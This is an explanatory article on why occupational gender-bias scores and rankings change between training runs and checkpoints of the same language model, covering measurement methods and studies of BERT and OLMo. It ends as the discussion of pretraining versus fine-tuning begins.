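# Why gender rankings of occupations change between versions of the same language model

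## How occupations are scored and ranked by gender

A language model has occupational gender bias if it tends to link some jobs with men and others with women, for example by being more likely to use "she" with "nurse" and "he" with "carpenter". Researchers measure this bias by giving each occupation a score for how strongly the model links it with men or women. Some then rank the occupations from most male to most female, while others combine the scores into a total to compare one model with another.

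Training the same model again can change its gender scores, which is a problem for both uses. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, 25 times with the same code and text. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They measured how closely each copy's gender scores for 60 occupations followed the real share of women in those jobs, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The copy from seed 0 scored 0.368 and the copy from seed 1 scored 0.571 (p = 0.009). Across all 25 copies, the figure ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy on the same test stayed close to 62.6%.

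Those correlations would be equal if one copy's scores were just a stretched or shifted version of another's. They are not equal, so the occupations' relative scores must differ between the two copies. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, directly compared the scores of 923 occupations across five of the same BERT runs. Scores from two different seeds correlated at only about 0.60, so the order of occupations changes with the seed even when the training recipe stays the same.

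### What a seed changes

BERT is an encoder, a language model that reads a whole sentence and can predict a hidden word in it. Given "[blank] is a doctor", it returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The original BERT gives "He" 62% and "She" 32%, as Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) report in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. RoBERTa is the same type of encoder, trained for longer on more text. The generative models behind today's chatbots instead predict the next word from only the words before it. Most experiments on unstable gender scores date from 2020 to 2022 and use encoders. Researchers still study encoders, and in *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and saved it at intervals to see when gender information appears.

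An encoder is trained in two stages. In the first and much longer stage, pretraining, a program hides words in a large body of general text, the model guesses them, and the program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the right guesses more probable. Sellam and colleagues ran two million such steps on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, with 256 stretches of text per step. Nothing in this procedure refers to gender bias. The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training on labelled examples of a specific task, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to.

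Pretraining and fine-tuning both involve randomness. In pretraining, a seed determines the model's starting weights, which are small random numbers, and the order of the training text. Fine-tuning uses its own seed to set the starting weights of the task-specific layers and the order of the labelled examples. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained at least five pronoun-resolving models on top of each pretrained BERT, so that they could distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of the fine-tuning seed.

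A training run is one complete execution of a training recipe with one seed, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run or at its end. Sellam and colleagues also published 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five of their runs. A single BERT run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so most researchers download the one public checkpoint and report its score as a fact about BERT. Strictly, the score describes only the artifact, which is the particular file they tested. The procedure, meaning the architecture, text and training method, could have produced many such files, so a claim about it requires testing several. A "model variant" is any version that differs from another in seed, checkpoint, size or training stage.

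Generative models add a source of chance that is separate from training. They draw each next word at random from their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose something other than the most likely word. A seed can fix these draws too, but a sampling seed does not change the model's weights. Suppose someone asks one checkpoint for twenty stories about a plumber and gets sixteen men and four women, then asks again and gets fourteen and six. Generating enough stories can estimate that checkpoint's share of men to any desired precision, but it can't show what share a second training run would have produced.

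Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, separate the effects of training stage from those of sampling. They took four checkpoints from successive stages of one line of training of OLMo 3, an open generative model. They prompted each checkpoint at four temperatures for stories about workers in 15 occupations with two levels of education, leaving the worker's gender open, and generated 20 stories for each combination. A separate language model then labelled each main character as male, female or neither, so an occupation's score is in effect the share of its stories about women. The labelling adds some error, since the label matched the gender only 90.5% of the time when the prompt had stated it. All four checkpoints descend from the same pretraining run, so the study cannot show what effect a different pretraining seed would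 have. Testing that requires repeating the pretraining of a generative model, as *PolyPythias* (2025) does with fifty runs that vary in seed and size.

An encoder's fill-in-the-blank score is computed without random sampling, so the same checkpoint and sentence give the same probabilities every time. Any change in the score therefore comes from the weights or the wording of the test.

### Scores from a single sentence

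The simplest test uses a template, a fixed sentence with a slot for the occupation. Tang and Jiang used "[blank] is a nurse", along with a version that has "works as", and put each of their 923 occupations in the slot. For a checkpoint m and a template t, the pronoun ratio is

r(m, t) = P(he | m, t) / P(she | m, t)

A ratio above 1 leans male and a ratio below 1 leans female. BERT's figures for "doctor" give 0.62 / 0.32, or about 1.9. Many researchers take the logarithm of the ratio, which puts the neutral point at zero and makes the scale symmetrical. Ratios of 4 and 1/4 become +1.39 and −1.39, which average to zero, whereas the plain ratios average to 2.1, which appears to lean male. The logarithm doesn't change the order of the occupations, but it can change averages and correlations.

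The ratio leaves out every word except the two pronouns. That hardly matters for "doctor", since "he" and "she" together have 94% of the probability. But when the model puts most of its probability on other words, the ratio compares two small numbers, and a slight change in either can change it a lot. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl and colleagues (2020) caution that the words of the template influence the pronoun probabilities, because BERT's representation of each word depends on its whole context, and that researchers choose both the sentences and the occupation lists. The test also doesn't carry over easily to other languages. In Dutch, as Klein and colleagues note, "zij" means both "she" and "they".

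On the plain ratio most occupations come out male, partly because "he" is often the likelier word in such a sentence whatever the job. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a correction for this, which they explain with the word "programmer":

1. Hide the pronoun in "[blank] is a programmer" and read off the probability of "he".
2. Hide the occupation as well, giving "[blank] is a [blank]", and read off the probability of "he" in the first position. This is the prior, the model's expectation before it knows the job.
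3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.
4. Do the same for "she", and subtract the result from the result for "he".

Kurita and colleagues call the outcome the log probability bias score. Writing t₀ for the sentence with both words hidden, a little rearranging gives

score = log r(m, t) − log r(m, t₀)

The prior-corrected score is the logarithm of the pronoun ratio after dividing it by the ratio the model gives when both the pronoun and the occupation are hidden. When Kurita and colleagues scored job titles from the 1,000 best-paid records in a Maryland county's payroll, 88.5% of the titles still leaned male after this correction.

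Whether to apply prior correction at all is also debatable. Delobelle and colleagues describe earlier work on a Dutch model that treated the general lean towards male pronouns as the sign of bias. On that view, prior correction subtracts what the researcher is trying to measure.

Because t₀ contains no occupation, its ratio is the same for the whole checkpoint. Prior correction therefore multiplies every occupation's ratio by the same constant, 1 / r(m, t₀), which leaves their order within the checkpoint unchanged. The table shows this with invented probabilities for four occupations in two training runs of one recipe.

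| Occupation (invented figures) | Run A: he, she | Run A: ratio | Run A: corrected | Run B: he, she | Run B: ratio | Run B: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 0.80, 0.10 | 8.00 | 5.33 | 0.77, 0.11 | 7.00 | 5.83 |
| Doctor | 0.60, 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.52, 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Librarian | 0.48, 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.56, 0.35 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Nurse | 0.18, 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21, 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
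| (occupation hidden) | 0.30, 0.20 | 1.50 | | 0.30, 0.25 | 1.20 | |

In run A, the correction divides every score by 1.5. The score for "librarian" falls from 1.20 to 0.80, a sign flip from leaning male to leaning female. The order of the four occupations stays the same because dividing two positive numbers by the same positive constant cannot change which is larger. The correlation of the scores with any outside figure also stays the same.

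The correction can change how an occupation compares between checkpoints, because each checkpoint has its own constant (and estimates of the prior are unstable). On the plain ratio, "carpenter" is more male in run A (8.00) than in run B (7.00), but after correction it is more male in run B (5.83) than in run A (5.33). The correction can also change the ranking within a checkpoint if the researcher doesn't use a single t₀. Computing one prior for "is a [blank]" and another for "is an [blank]" gives two constants, and then "engineer" can overtake "doctor" through the correction alone.

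### Scores from a task

Other tests fine-tune the encoder first and look for gender in how it does a job. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fine-tuned BERT to rate how alike two sentences are in meaning. For each occupation they then took three sentences that differ only in their subject, for instance with a doctor, a woman or a man who "is walking". With sim for the model's rating of a pair of these sentences, the similarity difference is

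d = sim(woman, doctor) − sim(man, doctor)

A model that doesn't associate "doctor" with either gender should score about zero. A positive score means a female association, the reverse of the pronoun ratio. D'Amour and colleagues correlated the differences with the share of women in each occupation for 100 fine-tuned models that differed only in their random seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

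The bias correlations of 0.368 and 0.571 for seeds 0 and 1 come from Winogender, a test that Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which words refer to the same person. In one Winogender sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" must be the paramedic. In the paired sentence, "she" was already dead, so "she" must be the passenger. Replacing "she" with "he" or "they" should not change the answer. Rudinger and colleagues wrote two such templates for each of 60 occupations. Each template has three pronoun options and two ways to refer to the other person (a specific term such as "the passenger", or just "someone"), which makes 720 sentences in total. They had ten people answer each sentence, and the majority chose the intended answer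 for 718 of them.

An occupation's score is the percentage of its "she" sentences in which the system picks the occupation, minus the same percentage for its "he" sentences. Scores range from −100, where the system picks the occupation in every "he" sentence and no "she" sentence, to 100, where the reverse is true. With four sentences per pronoun, a single system's scores change in steps of 25. There are only nine possible values for 60 occupations, so a ranking of them contains many ties, and one changed answer can move an occupation past a whole group of others. Averaging over several fine-tuned models makes the steps smaller.

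The bias correlation then relates these scores to the workforce. With sᵢ for the score of occupation i, wᵢ for the percentage of women who work in it, and bars for averages, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(wᵢ − w̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(wᵢ − w̄)²]

Rudinger and colleagues tested three systems. The one that used hand-written rules reached 0.55, and the two that learned from data each reached 0.31.

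The formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, so r measures only the pattern across occupations. It stays the same if every score is halved or shifted towards men by the same amount. Correlations alone therefore don't show a general shift towards men, which can be serious. The rule-based system linked 72% of male pronouns to the occupation but only 29% of female ones. None of the three systems resolved a female pronoun to "manager", although women made up 38.5% of American managers.

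*WinoPron* (2024) criticizes Winogender for treating different grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent, and for limiting its bias analysis to "he" and "she". Rudinger and colleagues claimed only that the Winogender test can demonstrate bias in a system, not prove its absence.

### Labour statistics as a yardstick

The percentages of women come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes them by occupation from a survey of households. They are useful mainly because they give researchers a fixed reference outside the model, but researchers still have to choose a year and match the Bureau's categories to everyday job names. Rudinger and colleagues compared their results with figures for 2015, while Gadhia and colleagues used those for 2025. Gadhia and colleagues also had to pair "scientist" with the whole of the life, physical and social sciences because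 the Bureau had no closer category.

Some tests use the statistics only to sort occupations into two groups by majority gender, regardless of how large the majority is. Zhao and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built the WinoBias test from 40 occupations. The test compares a system's accuracy on sentences that fit a job's majority gender (90% of nurses in their figures were women) with its accuracy on sentences that go against it.

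The workforce figures are not a target for models to match. A high bias correlation means that a model's scores follow the existing division of labour, which may be harmless in a model used to describe the workforce but harmful in one that screens job applicants. A correlation near zero does not mean that a model is neutral, since it can have strong gender associations that do not correlate with employment.

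### Ranking occupations and ranking models

Occupations are ranked within one checkpoint, but ranking models requires a single number for each model, such as the bias correlation. In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) used two other measures to compare small and large versions of the same models. Both use the prior-corrected log score, with its sign set to be positive when the model favours the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation. "Agreement" is the percentage of occupations with a positive score, and the "average bias score" is the mean score over all occupations.

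For the invented runs, suppose that women hold most jobs as nurses and librarians and men most jobs as doctors and carpenters. Run A then has an agreement of 100% and an average bias score of 0.99. Run B has 75% and 0.74, because "librarian" leans the wrong way. Run A therefore counts as the more biased of the two. Without prior correction its agreement would drop to 75% as well, level with run B, while both averages would stay where they are. (With two male and two female occupations, the constant cancels out of the mean.)

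A model's average bias score and its ranking of occupations can change independently. Halving every log score in a model would halve the average but leave the occupations in the same order. If "doctor" and "carpenter" swapped scores, the ranking would change but the average would not, so a stable average is not evidence that the ranking has stayed the same.

In a rank reversal, two occupations or two models change places when someone repeats the measurement on another variant. In the table, "doctor" and "librarian" change places between run A and run B, but there is no sign flip because both lean male on the plain ratio in both runs. The correction in run A flipped the sign for "librarian" and left every rank unchanged. Which kind of change matters depends on the claim. The claim that a model associates librarians with women no longer holds after a sign flip. A list of the ten most male-coded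 jobs becomes wrong if a job on the list changes places with one off it.

Three possibilities could explain why scores and rankings change between variants. The training text may fix a largely stable ranking, from which individual variants deviate slightly. Each training run may instead arrive at its own ranking because the training objective does not determine one, a condition called underspecification. Or much of the change may come from the test, because it uses few sentences and hand-picked words, which can turn small changes in a model into large changes in its scores.

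## The case that rankings reflect the training text

One public checkpoint can represent BERT in general if another training run would have produced much the same ranking. There is a good argument that it would. People write "he" about some jobs far more often than about others, and a language model lowers its training error by predicting pronouns in those proportions. Every run that trains well should therefore produce similar scores.

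Take all the training sentences in which a hidden pronoun refers to a nurse, and suppose that the right answer is "he" in a share p of them and "she" in the rest. If the model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" the remainder, its average error on these sentences is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Pretraining reduces this quantity, the cross-entropy, which is lowest at q = p, where the model's probability equals the proportion in the text. At this minimum, the pronoun ratio is p / (1 − p), or about 0.11 if one nurse in ten is a "he". The ratio does not depend on the seed, or on the architecture if the model is flexible enough to reach q = p.

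The argument is weaker for rare occupations. A model that gives "he" a 20% probability where the text uses it 10% of the time increases its error by only about 0.04 per sentence. That adds up over many thousands of sentences about nurses, but it barely affects the total error for a job that appears a few dozen times. The test sentence may also never occur in the text, so the model's answer would depend on how it generalises from other sentences. The argument then holds only if the text and the model's design also determine how the model generalises.

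Some evidence suggests that design matters less than the training text, at least among modern models. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) compares transformers, the architecture behind both BERT and today's generative models, with n-gram models, which are older and predict each word from a fixed number of preceding ones. The bias of the n-gram models depended heavily on that number, whereas transformers were robust to changes in their architecture. The period the training text came from had a significant effect. But the same deliberately added bias affected different architectures differently, so the text alone does not determine the result.

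### From the corpus to the model

Comparing a model's scores with its training text requires access to that text, which is rarely available for commercial models. The developers of OLMo 7B, an open generative model, published its training corpus, Dolma. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) retrieved 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. They then had the model continue 23 sentence openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", 50 times each at four sampling settings. They did the same with two fine-tuned versions of the model, which brought the total to over three million texts. They kept only the texts whose gendered words were all male or all female.

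In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" was the most female, at 84.8%. The share of women in the model's texts correlated strongly with the share in the corpus, whatever the prompt or sampling setting. Construction and extraction was the most lopsided sector in both, averaging 37 percentage points from an even split in the corpus and 43 in the model's texts. Healthcare support, cleaning and personal care were the three most balanced sectors in both.

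Women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the model's texts than in the Dolma corpus. It was about 2 points lower in healthcare support and almost 16 points lower in farming, fishing and forestry, but 2.7 points higher in cleaning jobs. Such uneven differences can reorder occupations whose shares of women are close in the corpus. The counts are also crude, since a "he" in the same sentence as "nurse" may refer to the patient.

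After fine-tuning, the model's output matched the training text less closely. In the two fine-tuned versions, women's share was 10.5 and 27.1 points higher than in Dolma, and the correlation with the corpus was moderate to low. Thaler and colleagues had to give these versions questions instead of sentence openings, which may account for some of the change. The fine-tuning text does not necessarily explain such a shift. Fine-tuning made OLMo 3 write about women more often, but Gadhia and colleagues found that most of the 15 occupations they studied appeared mainly with men in the text used for that stage.

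The larger difficulty for a pretrained model's ranking is that OLMo 7B comes from a single pretraining run. Two runs can each correlate strongly with the text but much less with each other. Suppose that each run's scores correlate with the text at 0.8, and that the runs deviate from the text in unrelated ways. The two runs then correlate with each other at only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, close to the 0.60 that Tang and Jiang found between BERT seeds. So even if the text shapes the ranking, one checkpoint's ranking may not be typical. The correlation between runs would be higher than 0.64 if they shared some deviations, for instance because the architecture exaggerated the same stereotypes every time.

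*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) extends the comparison to BERT and to BabyLMs, models that researchers can pretrain cheaply on a small corpus. Men appeared more often than women in the training text of both, and both leaned male. However, this finding concerns the models' overall lean, not their ranking of occupations.

### Setting the proportions by hand

A correlation between text and scores does not show that the text caused the scores. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, tested this by writing the training text themselves. They gave each of 258 occupations a preset probability of being male, say 60% for "nurse". They put each occupation into 30 templates, such as "the [occupation] enjoyed [blank] lunch", and drew the pronoun for each sentence at random according to that probability. Then they fine-tuned the public BERT checkpoint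 on 70% of these sentences, hiding only the pronouns.

To see what BERT had learned, the researchers put the occupations into 20 new templates and averaged the pronoun probabilities for each occupation. They did this for 66 sets of preset probabilities, some mostly male and some mostly female, some tightly bunched and some widely spread. They trained five models per set, 330 in total.

BERT can learn the proportions well enough for its pronoun probabilities to reproduce them in sentences it has not seen. How reliably it does so is harder to judge, because Schröder and colleagues used only models in which the preset text accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the scores (an R² above 0.7), which partly explains the good match. Scores based on the geometry of BERT's internal vectors recovered the proportions much less well. The best of them reached an average R² of about 0.4, with large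 differences between models.

Comparing the five models in each set is close to a test of repeatability. On the fill-in-the-blank test, the spread of the occupation scores differed by about 10% between them, but this does not show that the order of the occupations was stable. The five training texts also differed, because Schröder and colleagues drew the pronouns again each time. With 30 sentences, an occupation preset at 50% male will usually end up between 32% and 68% male. Some of the variation between repeats therefore came from the text, which would support the view that the training text determines the rankings.

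The experiment is good evidence that text can determine an encoder's gender scores when every sentence is about an occupation and every hidden word is a pronoun, but pretraining text is very different. All 330 models also started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the pretraining seed, which is the point in dispute.

### Training word embeddings 32 times

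The most direct test is to repeat the whole training with different seeds. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) did this in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* for static word embeddings, which are simpler and older than BERT. A static embedding algorithm reads a corpus and gives each word a single vector (a list of numbers) that is the same in every sentence. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors.

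Du and colleagues used two algorithms, skip-gram and GloVe, and three corpora: Wikipedia articles and a year of posts from each of two Reddit forums, one on science and one on history. They trained 32 sets of word vectors for each combination of algorithm and corpus, changing only the random seed, for 192 sets in total. They scored two published lists of occupations, with 320 and 76 words, as well as adjectives, 10,000 common English words and the full vocabulary of each corpus.

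Each score compares a word w with a gendered pair, such as "father" (m) and "mother" (f). Du and colleagues used 23 pairs and three scoring rules:

- Word association subtracts one similarity from another: cos(w, m) − cos(w, f), where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way.
- The relational inner product measures how far w extends along the line from f to m: w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖.
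- The neighbourhood metric takes the 100 words nearest to w, subtracts the number that lean female from the number that lean male, and divides by 100.

The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured. One version, the only one that bears directly on rankings, compares all the words on a list across the 32 seeds for each gendered pair. A high ICC in this version means that the words keep their distances from one another when the seed changes, as a stable ranking requires. The other version compares the 23 gendered pairs across seeds for each word, which shows whether the same pairs keep giving that word its highest and lowest scores.

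Most pairs and most words had an ICC above 0.6 under all three rules. This is not a demanding threshold, since values from 0.5 to 0.75 are conventionally considered moderate and values from 0.75 to 0.9 good.

Scores for rare words were less reliable, as the argument from training error predicts. With skip-gram on Wikipedia, 0.01% of the 10,000 common words had an ICC below 0.5, compared with a still small 0.1% of the full vocabulary. In a regression across all the words, the choice of algorithm accounted for 18% of the differences in reliability and the choice of corpus for only about 1%. The corpus figure means that scores from the three corpora were about equally repeatable. The text could still have a large influence on the scores themselves.

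The three scoring rules agreed poorly when measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), but the words' scores under different rules still correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92. Both can be true because the ICC falls when one rule spreads the scores more widely than another, while an ordinary correlation does not. The rules probably rank the words in a broadly similar order, with many closely scored words changing places.

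Du and colleagues left contextual models such as BERT to future work, and there are good reasons to expect less stability there. A new seed can rotate a whole set of static vectors without changing any of the angles or lengths in it. This rotation does not affect any of the three scoring rules, which depend only on angles and lengths. An encoder such as BERT instead computes a new vector for "nurse" in each sentence through many layers of weights, and differences in any layer can affect the probability of "he". The usual template test also relies on one gendered pair, "he" and "she", whereas Du and colleagues could average a word's scores over 23 pairs.

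### Evidence from larger models

Pretraining a large generative model many times is very expensive, but repeating its fine-tuning is easier. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo 7B and Google's T5-11B, using three random seeds for each. They measured 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, such as the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". These are not gender biases, so the results bear on occupational rankings only by analogy.

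Individual bias scores varied between seeds, slightly more than the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Itzhak and colleagues averaged each bias over the three seeds and compared the averages with the scores of the original fine-tuned models. The correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They conclude that averaging largely recovers the original pattern, but this is generous, since correlations of that size mean the averages account for only 24% and 35% of the variation in the original scores. Some of the gap may come from shortcuts in the training. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added weights, and they cut T5's fine-tuning data from 15 million examples to 350,000.

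Their second experiment is stronger. They also fine-tuned each model on the other's data, then tested whether models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model or when they shared fine-tuning data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tight and well separated. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Even the groups based on pretrained model overlapped a great deal, but the pretrained model clearly mattered more than the fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

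This shows that much of a model's bias pattern is in place before fine-tuning, but it does not identify the pretraining text as the source. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining seed. Their fine-tuned versions would group the same way whether the text set the pattern or each pretraining run produced its own pattern, which fine-tuning then preserved.

### What the text view predicts

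Pretraining the same model repeatedly on the same text with different random seeds can help distinguish between these possibilities. If the text and the model's design determine the ranking, common occupations should keep their positions better than rare ones, and swaps should mostly involve occupations with nearly equal scores. Changing the text should also change the ranking far more than changing the seed.

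Above all, rankings from repeated training runs should correlate highly. If the training text and model design account for 90% of the variation in each run's scores, and the rest is unrelated from run to run, the scores from any two runs should correlate at about 0.9. One public checkpoint would then be fairly representative of the models that text and design produce.

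## The case that each training run has its own ranking

There is also good reason to expect each training run to produce its own ranking. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues argue that a training procedure can leave much of a model's behaviour to chance. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, which is similar to the training data but not used in training. If training leaves the gender scores of occupations open in this way, each run can produce a different ranking, and comparing the models' accuracy on held-out data will not reveal the difference.

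### How equally good models can disagree

Pretraining reduces a single number, the average error over all hidden words. With sₖ for the share of hidden words that come from sentences of kind k, and Lₖ for the average error on those words, this number is

L = Σ sₖ Lₖ

Suppose the text uses "he" and "she" equally often for librarians. One model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%, and another gives the reverse. Both have the same error on these sentences, −0.5 log 0.6 − 0.5 log 0.4 = 0.714, compared with a minimum of 0.693 for a model that gives each pronoun 50%. If one hidden word in 100,000 comes from such sentences, each model's average error is only 0.0000002 higher than if it gave each pronoun 50%. Yet the pronoun ratio is 1.5 in one model and 0.67 in the other, so "librarian" leans male in the first and female in the second.

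More training would push both models towards 50%, but weakly, because the push is proportional to sₖ. A test sentence that never occurs in the text exerts no push, so the model's answer to it depends on weights that training fitted to other sentences. Many settings of the weights fit those other sentences about equally well, and the starting weights and the order of the text determine which setting a run reaches.

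A training run's random seed could affect which pronoun a model favors in "[blank] is a nurse", since nothing in the sentence settles it. Pronoun probabilities can still follow a pattern when the sentence leaves the pronoun open. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) tested sentences that mention a year or a country but no occupation, such as "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager". The probabilities varied with the year and the country in models ranging from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo. McMilin proposes that this comes from the training text, which may cover women less evenly for earlier periods and for some countries. Since models with different designs showed similar patterns, the seed probably matters most where neither the sentence nor the training text favors one pronoun.

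*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between what practitioners want from a model and what the training procedure enforces. BERT's training, for example, has no step that checks the order of occupations. If the training text rewards a stereotype, identically trained models should all learn it, but if the procedure is underspecified, their faults should differ. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues kept the training procedure and data fixed, changed only the random seed, and checked that held-out performance barely moved. They then gave the models a "stress test", a set of inputs that probes one behaviour.

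### One hundred models from one recipe

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT Large, a version of BERT with 340 million weights, five times on the same Wikipedia text and books. They fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times to rate sentence similarity and 20 times to resolve pronouns, giving 100 models for each task. On the pronoun task, they scored each occupation by the change in the probability of picking it when the pronoun's gender changed.

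| Task | Held-out performance | Bias correlation | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Pronoun resolution | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.08 |

Held-out performance is the correlation with human ratings for the similarity task and accuracy for the pronoun task. The pronoun models were within half a percentage point of one another in accuracy, but their bias correlations varied as widely as those Rudinger and colleagues found among three systems built in different ways, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.55. Picking the most accurate model would hardly affect the resulting bias correlation. For pronouns, the 95% interval for the rank correlation between accuracy and bias correlation runs from −0.13 to 0.28.

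All the bias correlations were positive, though, so no seed produced a model that overall linked women with male-dominated jobs. The training text therefore seems to limit how much the results vary between seeds.

The similarity test comes from *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020). They had already noticed that accuracy is a poor guide to gender associations. Two sizes of ALBERT, a relative of BERT with far fewer weights, both scored 0.92 on ordinary pronoun resolution but had bias correlations of 0.28 and 0.50. But with only one checkpoint of each size, that difference could be due to the seed as easily as to the size.

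D'Amour and colleagues took the 20 similarity models that shared one pretrained checkpoint and ran a principal component analysis on their ratings to find the pattern along which the models differed most. That pattern accounted for 22% of the variation. Twenty models allow at most 19 such patterns, so an even split would have given each about 5%. The sentence pairs at the pattern's extremes set "a man" beside a nurse or a receptionist, or "a woman" beside a mechanic, a carpenter or a doctor. Models at one end of the pattern rated these pairs as contradictory, while models at the other end did not.

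So the fine-tuning seeds seem to differ partly in how strong a stereotype they produce. This is a relatively mild kind of instability, because a model with weak stereotypes can still have "nurse" and "mechanic" at opposite ends of its ranking. But other influences on the scores then have more effect, so the occupations in between are more likely to change places. The remaining 78% of the variation could affect the order in any way.

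The five checkpoints also differed before any fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues ran them on StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model chooses between a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a nonsensical completion. The overall score rewards models for rejecting nonsense and for not preferring stereotypes, and it varied by 3.35 points among the five. That was a wider spread than among the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which differed in size, design and training text. The five checkpoints varied more in how much they preferred stereotypes than in how well they rejected nonsense, which is closer to what pretraining rewards. This fits underspecification well, but StereoSet also covers race and religion, and it does not rank occupations.

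One result in the same study favours the training text as the explanation. When the researchers trained word2vec, a static embedding method, with 20 seeds, the gender associations were strong and consistent every time, although the statistical significance of some racial associations depended on the seed. The gender result agrees with what Du and colleagues found for static embeddings, and it suggests that unstable gender scores are more of a problem in encoders.

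### Twenty-five pretraining seeds

Five pretraining runs is a small sample. Sellam and colleagues had 25 runs of the smaller BERT Base and trained five pronoun-resolving models on top of each. The bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 among these models.

Some of that range comes from training the pronoun models, so the researchers averaged the five results for each pretraining seed. The 25 averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. To estimate the spread if pretraining made no difference, they pooled all the runs and averaged random sets of five. Those averages had a standard deviation of 0.05, about half that of the real seeds.

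They also trained 25 pronoun models on each of five seeds to get steadier averages. The averages for seeds 0, 2, 3 and 4 moved closer together, so some of their apparent differences had been noise. Seed 1 stayed apart, with an average 0.203 above that of seed 0. A resampling test that allows for both the training runs and the choice of occupations gave a p-value of 0.009 for this difference. That value is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers ran the test after seeing that seed 1 stood out.

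A bias correlation compares a model's scores with the workforce, not with the scores of another model. But two bias correlations do limit how similar two sets of scores can be. If the scores correlate with the same workforce figures at r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other is at most

r₁r₂ + √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

For 0.1 and 0.7 this gives 0.07 + √(0.99 × 0.51) = 0.78. Geometrically, a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, after subtracting each list's average. A correlation of 0.1 puts one list of scores at an angle of about 84.3 degrees from the workforce figures, and 0.7 puts the other at about 45.6 degrees. The two lists of scores must then be at least 38.7 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.78.

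This ceiling is below the 0.9 to be expected if the text and the model's design accounted for 90% of the variation in every run. The real correlation between the two runs could be much lower, since 0.78 is only the best case. However, 0.1 and 0.7 are the extremes of more than a hundred models. For the averages of seeds 0 and 1, which are 0.368 and 0.571, the ceiling is 0.97, so those figures alone would allow almost the same ranking in both. The formula can rule out a common ranking for the most distant runs but says very little about a typical pair. (Tang and Jiang's direct comparison of occupation scores is more useful there.)

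Sellam and colleagues found that the bias correlation varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.11. With 60 occupations, chance alone would produce about 0.10 if every seed had the same underlying correlation with the workforce, 0.45, and the rest of each occupation's score were drawn at random for each seed. If the seeds shared most of their deviations from the workforce, as the text view implies, the spread should be much smaller, unless some seeds also produce stronger stereotypes than others. The principal component analysis suggests that fine-tuning seeds do differ in that way, and pretraining seeds may as well. The spread is therefore good evidence that something about gender changes with the pretraining seed, but we can't tell from it how much of the change is reordering.

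### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a single checkpoint can fine-tune it many times and average the results, but cannot average over pretraining runs that nobody has published. It therefore matters whether the variation comes from pretraining or fine-tuning, and the two BERT studies seem to disagree on this.

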